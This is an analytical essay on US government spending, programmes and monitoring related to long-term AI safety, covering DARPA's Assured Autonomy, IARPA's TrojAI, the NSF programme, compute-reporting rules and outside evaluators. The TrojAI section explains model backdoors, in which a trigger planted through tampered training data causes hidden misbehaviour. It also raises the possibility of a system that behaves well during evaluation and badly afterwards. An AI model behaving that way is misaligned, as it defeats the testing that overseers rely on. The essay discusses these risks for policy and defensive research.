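The published budgets don't show how much the US government has spent on long-term AI safety since 2016. Agencies started several programmes on safer AI, but mostly to make near-term systems reliable or to protect them from attackers. The clearest exception is a National Science Foundation (NSF) programme that opened in 2023 with help from a private charity. The council had also advised officials to watch for milestones on the way to general AI, but officials don't seem to have published a list of them.

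### Research spending

The National Science and Technology Council's 2016 report put federal spending on unclassified AI research at about $1.1 billion in 2015 and, on preliminary estimates, $1.2 billion in 2016, but gave no figure for safety. Recommendation 13 called for a steady increase in public and private AI research, especially basic research and long-term, high-risk work. The council cited studies suggesting that spending on research of all kinds was only a quarter to a half of the best level for economic growth. Jason Furman, President Obama's chief economic adviser, had said at the New York workshop that his biggest worry about AI was having too little of it.

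That is an argument for more AI research of every kind, so an agency could have complied with the wording of Recommendation 13 by spending the whole increase on making AI more capable.

Even the overall increase is hard to check, because the government changed the way it counts. It first collected AI figures in their present form for the 2020 budget, when the administration requested $973.5 million for non-defence AI research, according to Federal Budget IQ (2019). The earlier figure of $1.1 billion included military research, so the lower request does not necessarily mean a cut. NITRD's *AI R&D Investments Dashboard* treats the 2020 request as a new baseline. The council later described the growth in AI research spending from 2018 to 2024 as "unprecedented", so agencies probably did what Recommendation 13 called for, though they might have done so without it.

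These accounts do not list safety spending separately. Agencies report their computing research under broad headings, one of which is AI, and their AI totals also include AI work reported under other headings. The Department of Energy's AI request for 2020, for example, was $119.5 million, of which $71 million came under AI and most of the rest under high-capability computing. The NSF requested $193.88 million under the AI heading that year. It named safety, along with security, robustness and explainability, as one of many subjects for a new group of research centres, but the total does not show how much was for safety.

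### The implementation framework

The task force's main proposal for addressing scattered spending was the first recommendation of the 2016 plan. Under it, agencies would work through NITRD on an implementation framework that took account of each agency's mission and budget.

Two years later, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Update from the National Science and Technology Council Select Committee* (2018) reported that the committee had discussed ways to track the plan's implementation and had asked a working group to draft one. In its 2019 update, the National Science and Technology Council announced that it had "established a new framework" consisting of three groups: the Select Committee would set priorities, the Subcommittee on Machine Learning and AI would carry them out, and a NITRD working group of programme managers would coordinate research and report spending.

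The 2016 task force had also suggested a working group, and such committees can be useful, but they don't show which research needs are funded. The 2019 update still said that "detailed roadmaps should be developed" to implement the plan, and no such roadmap for AI seems to have been published.

The government also published a cybersecurity research plan in 2016, and officials wrote implementation roadmaps for it. NITRD (2019) attached one to the 2020 budget, listing existing and proposed federal projects, and NITRD did the same for the 2021 budget. A similar list for AI would have had rows for value learning and confinement, and would have shown whether any federal projects addressed them.

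For AI, the government published progress reports instead. The first, NITRD's *2016–2019 Progress Report*, came out in November 2019 and matched the work of 23 agencies to the plan's strategies, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The report's three key messages were that federal AI research was broad, that the country benefited from having many agencies involved, and that the research had produced breakthroughs. It described the activities as "highlights", so it can't show what agencies neglected.

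### Programmes credited to Strategy 4

In its 2019 update, the National Science and Technology Council listed several new efforts under Strategy 4, which covers safety and security. The Department of Transportation had issued guidance on automated vehicles, and by May 2019 fourteen companies had published voluntary safety self-assessments. IARPA and DARPA had announced three programmes on attacks against AI systems. By the time of the council's *2020–2024 Progress Report* (2024), eleven agencies had work under Strategy 4, ranging from software that spots doctored videos to a request for public comment on AI audits.

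The council called the work in the 2024 report "a comprehensive response to the 2023 Strategic Plan update", but some of the programmes began years before that update. Officials had matched existing work to the strategies, which doesn't show that the strategies caused the work.

Three of the programmes come closest to the long-term safety paragraph:

| Programme | Agency | Start | Problem | Nearest long-term need |
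|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assured Autonomy | DARPA | August 2017 | Showing that vehicles that use machine learning are safe | Self-monitoring |
| TrojAI | IARPA | December 2018 | Finding hidden behaviour that an attacker has planted in a model | Evaluation before release |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | NSF | February 2023 | Getting strong evidence that a learning system is safe | Self-monitoring |

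### Assured Autonomy

DARPA (2017) announced Assured Autonomy ten months after the 2016 plan, but gave military reasons for it. A 2016 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had emphasised that people must be able to trust autonomous systems and tell whether a system in use is still working reliably. DARPA's briefing for potential applicants also quoted a Pentagon strategy document from May 2015, before the White House project began. The document said that testing every possible state of an autonomous system was becoming "an unachievable goal".

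DARPA therefore wanted mathematical methods that could guarantee safety properties and keep checking them while a system was running. One such method tracks ranges of numbers through a program instead of testing one input at a time. Suppose an aircraft's warning system calculates a score of $2a - b$ from two camera measurements and sounds an alarm if the score is above 1. The measurements are slightly noisy, so $a$ could be anything from 0.9 to 1.1 and $b$ anything from 0.4 to 0.6. The lowest possible score is

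$$2 \times 0.9 - 0.6 = 1.2$$

The alarm will therefore sound for every reading in those ranges, including those nobody has tested. A real neural network has many such steps, and the calculated ranges tend to widen at each one, so the guarantee may become too loose to be useful.

The first phase took 18 months. Research teams built their methods into a few demonstration systems, and DARPA (2020) reported "early signs of progress" on vehicles for air, land and water. A later summary, *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)*, lists a set of software tools, safety workshops and a competition in verifying neural networks. By 2024 researchers had flown a system that warns a landing aircraft of objects on or near the runway, and the system made no errors in eight test flights.

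Eight flights are a small test. If each flight counts as one trial, a system that failed on 31 percent of flights would still have a 5 percent chance of completing all eight without a failure, since $0.69^8 \approx 0.05$. To show with the same confidence, by testing alone, that a system fails on fewer than one flight in a million, engineers would need about three million flights without a failure, which is why DARPA wanted proofs as well as tests.

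Assured Autonomy mainly addressed near-term reliability. Its methods for checking a running system could help with self-monitoring, and better proof techniques would help anyone who later tried to verify a more capable machine. A proof, however, requires a precise statement of what the system should do. Engineers can write one for a runway warning system, but the long-term problem includes systems whose goals nobody knows how to write down.

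### TrojAI

IARPA's programme is named after the Trojan horse. An attacker who can tamper with a model's training data may train it to misbehave only when its input contains a particular signal, or trigger. For example, a program that checks faces at a gate might work perfectly except that it lets in anyone wearing a certain hat. Ordinary tests are unlikely to find the trigger. If it is one of a million possible patterns and a tester tries 1,000 of them at random, the chance of finding it is 0.1 percent.

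Researchers therefore look for signs of tampering in the model itself. The National Institute of Standards and Technology runs a public challenge for IARPA in which researchers try to detect whether a model was trained on contaminated data and may contain hidden behaviour.

IARPA presented this as a security programme, but it may be more relevant to long-term safety than Assured Autonomy is. A capable system that behaved well during evaluation and badly afterwards would raise a similar problem, because inspectors could not rely on its test results. The 2016 task force wanted to confine systems during evaluation, but confinement does little good if the evaluation misses the danger.

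The similarity has limits. Researchers who study planted behaviour can plant some themselves and check whether their detector finds it. If a model developed a bad goal by accident during training, they would not know in advance what the detector should find, and there might be no single trigger to look for.

### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

The NSF's programme came closest to what the safety researchers had asked for in 2016. The agency posted the call for proposals on 27 February 2023, with deadlines that May and the following January. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* states that safe systems must withstand extreme events as well as be accurate and efficient, and that people must monitor them for unsafe behaviour. Applicants who claimed that a system met a safety standard had to support the claim with rigorous analysis, backed by experiments, mathematical proof or both.

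Two charitable funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, were partners in the programme. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to the NSF for it, under its work on "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". In 2016, Bostrom had advised officials to consult Open Philanthropy.

The NSF announced $10.9 million in grants, which went to 11 projects in the programme's first year, according to the GRASP Lab, a University of Pennsylvania robotics laboratory that had a share in one of them. The average was about $1 million per project. Open Philanthropy paid for almost half of this round if all of its $5 million went into it.

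The round totaled about 1 percent of what the government had spent on AI research in 2015, while Richard Mallah had asked for at least 5 percent. It was slightly more than the $10 million Elon Musk had given for safety research eight years earlier. In September 2018, DARPA had announced $2 billion over several years for a campaign called AI Next. *An Overview of Administration Activities in Artificial Intelligence* (Parker 2018) describes the campaign as covering robustness and security, as well as more capable algorithms and the automation of Pentagon paperwork.

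The council published the 2023 research plan three months after the call, so the plan's sentence on existential risk can't have prompted the programme. The NSF also did not limit the programme to advanced AI. The programme's summary covered self-monitoring fairly well but did not mention value learning or confinement. A project on safer robots could serve both the NSF's purpose and Open Philanthropy's. The NSF has since archived the call.

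None of the three programmes was about value learning or values that provably survive self-modification, although the NSF may have supported such work through its ordinary grants. For value learning, this may not have mattered much. The task force had looked for subjects that companies would neglect, but companies later developed a simple form of value learning themselves, because a chatbot that gives people the answers they prefer is a better product. Proving that a machine's values will survive repeated self-modification does not help companies sell chatbots, so the task force's case for public money was much stronger for that research.

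### Milestones towards general AI

The case for postponing specialised safety research depended heavily on monitoring, because the government would need some way to know when to start that research. Obama had hoped that people would see general AI coming.

In Recommendation 10, the council asked its Subcommittee on Machine Learning and AI to follow developments and report regularly to senior officials, "especially with regard to milestones". The Subcommittee was to update the list of milestones as experts' views changed and to consider reporting to the public. The council also asked the government to monitor AI in other countries (Recommendation 11) and companies to keep the government informed, including about milestones they were likely to reach soon (Recommendation 12).

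The council had no real list to update. It had asked researchers how the government could recognise that general AI might be approaching, and it reported three kinds of answer:

- **Broader tasks.** A single system handles a wider range of less structured work. The council's example was a robot as capable as a person at all routine housecleaning.
- **Unified methods.** One method replaces several that engineers had used for different purposes.
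- **Specific technical problems.** Researchers most often mentioned transfer learning, in which a system uses what it learned in one task to learn another much faster. A program trained to translate English into Spanish might quickly learn to translate Chinese into French, or to write poetry in Russian.

These suggestions were sensible, but an official would have had to add numbers to use them. Suppose a program needs a million examples to learn Chinese-to-French translation from scratch, but only 10,000, or 99 percent fewer, if it has already been trained on English and Spanish. The Subcommittee could have chosen a figure like this in advance and had somebody measure it every year.

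No public list of AI milestones or report on them seems to have appeared between 2016 and 2024, though officials may have received private briefings. Garris, the Subcommittee's co-chair, mentioned milestones in his 2017 slides, *National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence*, but named none. He listed reporting to federal officials on AI in government and industry among the Subcommittee's duties. In the 2019 update, the council described the Subcommittee as the body that carried out the Select Committee's instructions and maintained the research plan, and did not mention milestones. The White House made the Select Committee permanent in January 2021, so there was a standing group of senior officials to receive reports. In 2024 the council repeated its 2016 wording that the Subcommittee watched for "important technology milestones".

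AI has since reached two of the three kinds of milestone. Language models translate between many pairs of languages and write poetry in them, and the same basic method now works for text, images and computer code. The cleaning robot is still some way off. An official who watched only for the robot, the easiest of the three to picture, would have missed most of the past decade's progress.

The government has done somewhat better at monitoring AI in other countries. By August 2026 it had tested several Chinese models, which comes close to fulfilling Recommendation 11.

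### From voluntary updates to mandatory reports

Recommendation 12 was only a request to companies. This seemed less of a problem in 2016, because commercial laboratories regularly published their findings. But the council warned that if competition made the laboratories more secretive, monitoring might become harder and "public concern may increase".

President Biden made some reporting compulsory. Executive Order 14110, which he signed on 30 October 2023, required companies to tell the Commerce Department when they were training a model with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations, how they protected it from theft, and how it did in safety tests. The limit was lower for models trained mainly on biological data. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is

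$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of adjustable values in the model and $D$ is the number of words or parts of words in its training data. A model with a trillion adjustable values that trained on 17 trillion pieces of text would be just over the limit.

Officials can check a rule like this before anyone knows what a model can do. But it measures the computation used to train a model, whereas the council had wanted to track what models could do. As methods improve, the same capability takes less computation. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that algorithms were becoming about six times more efficient every year. At that rate, a result that took $10^{26}$ operations in October 2023 would take less than $5 \times 10^{23}$ three years later.

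President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. If he had kept it with the same limit, increasingly capable models could have fallen outside the order's scope, although the Commerce Department had the power to change the limit.

### Outside evaluators and secrecy

Private organisations also do some of the monitoring. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI by agreement with the companies. An outside evaluator may notice problems that a company has missed or would rather not mention, but it can examine only what the company lets it see.

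If an evaluator found that AI was greatly speeding up a company's own AI research, that would be close to the recursive self-improvement that the 2016 task force wrote about, even if people were still directing the work. Officials would probably want to know about this milestone more than any other.

But evidence that AI is speeding up AI research might also show other developers how to speed up, so the company would have a reason to keep it secret. Better evidence is more useful to a competitor, so a company has the most reason to withhold the most important findings. Someone worried about a race to build superintelligence might even agree with keeping the evidence secret. Outsiders would then have to take the evaluator's word for much of the conclusion.

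The council had foreseen that secrecy could make monitoring harder, but Recommendation 12 would not have solved the problem. Companies' updates to the government could be too reassuring, and a government that relied on them would have no easy way to find out. An evaluator with access to the companies' internal data could correct those updates.

Voluntary access, however, depends on the company's consent, and an agreement between a company and a nonprofit does not by itself give the government access to secret evidence. The European Union already has some compulsory powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself and fine companies that break the rules, as The Next Web reported that month.
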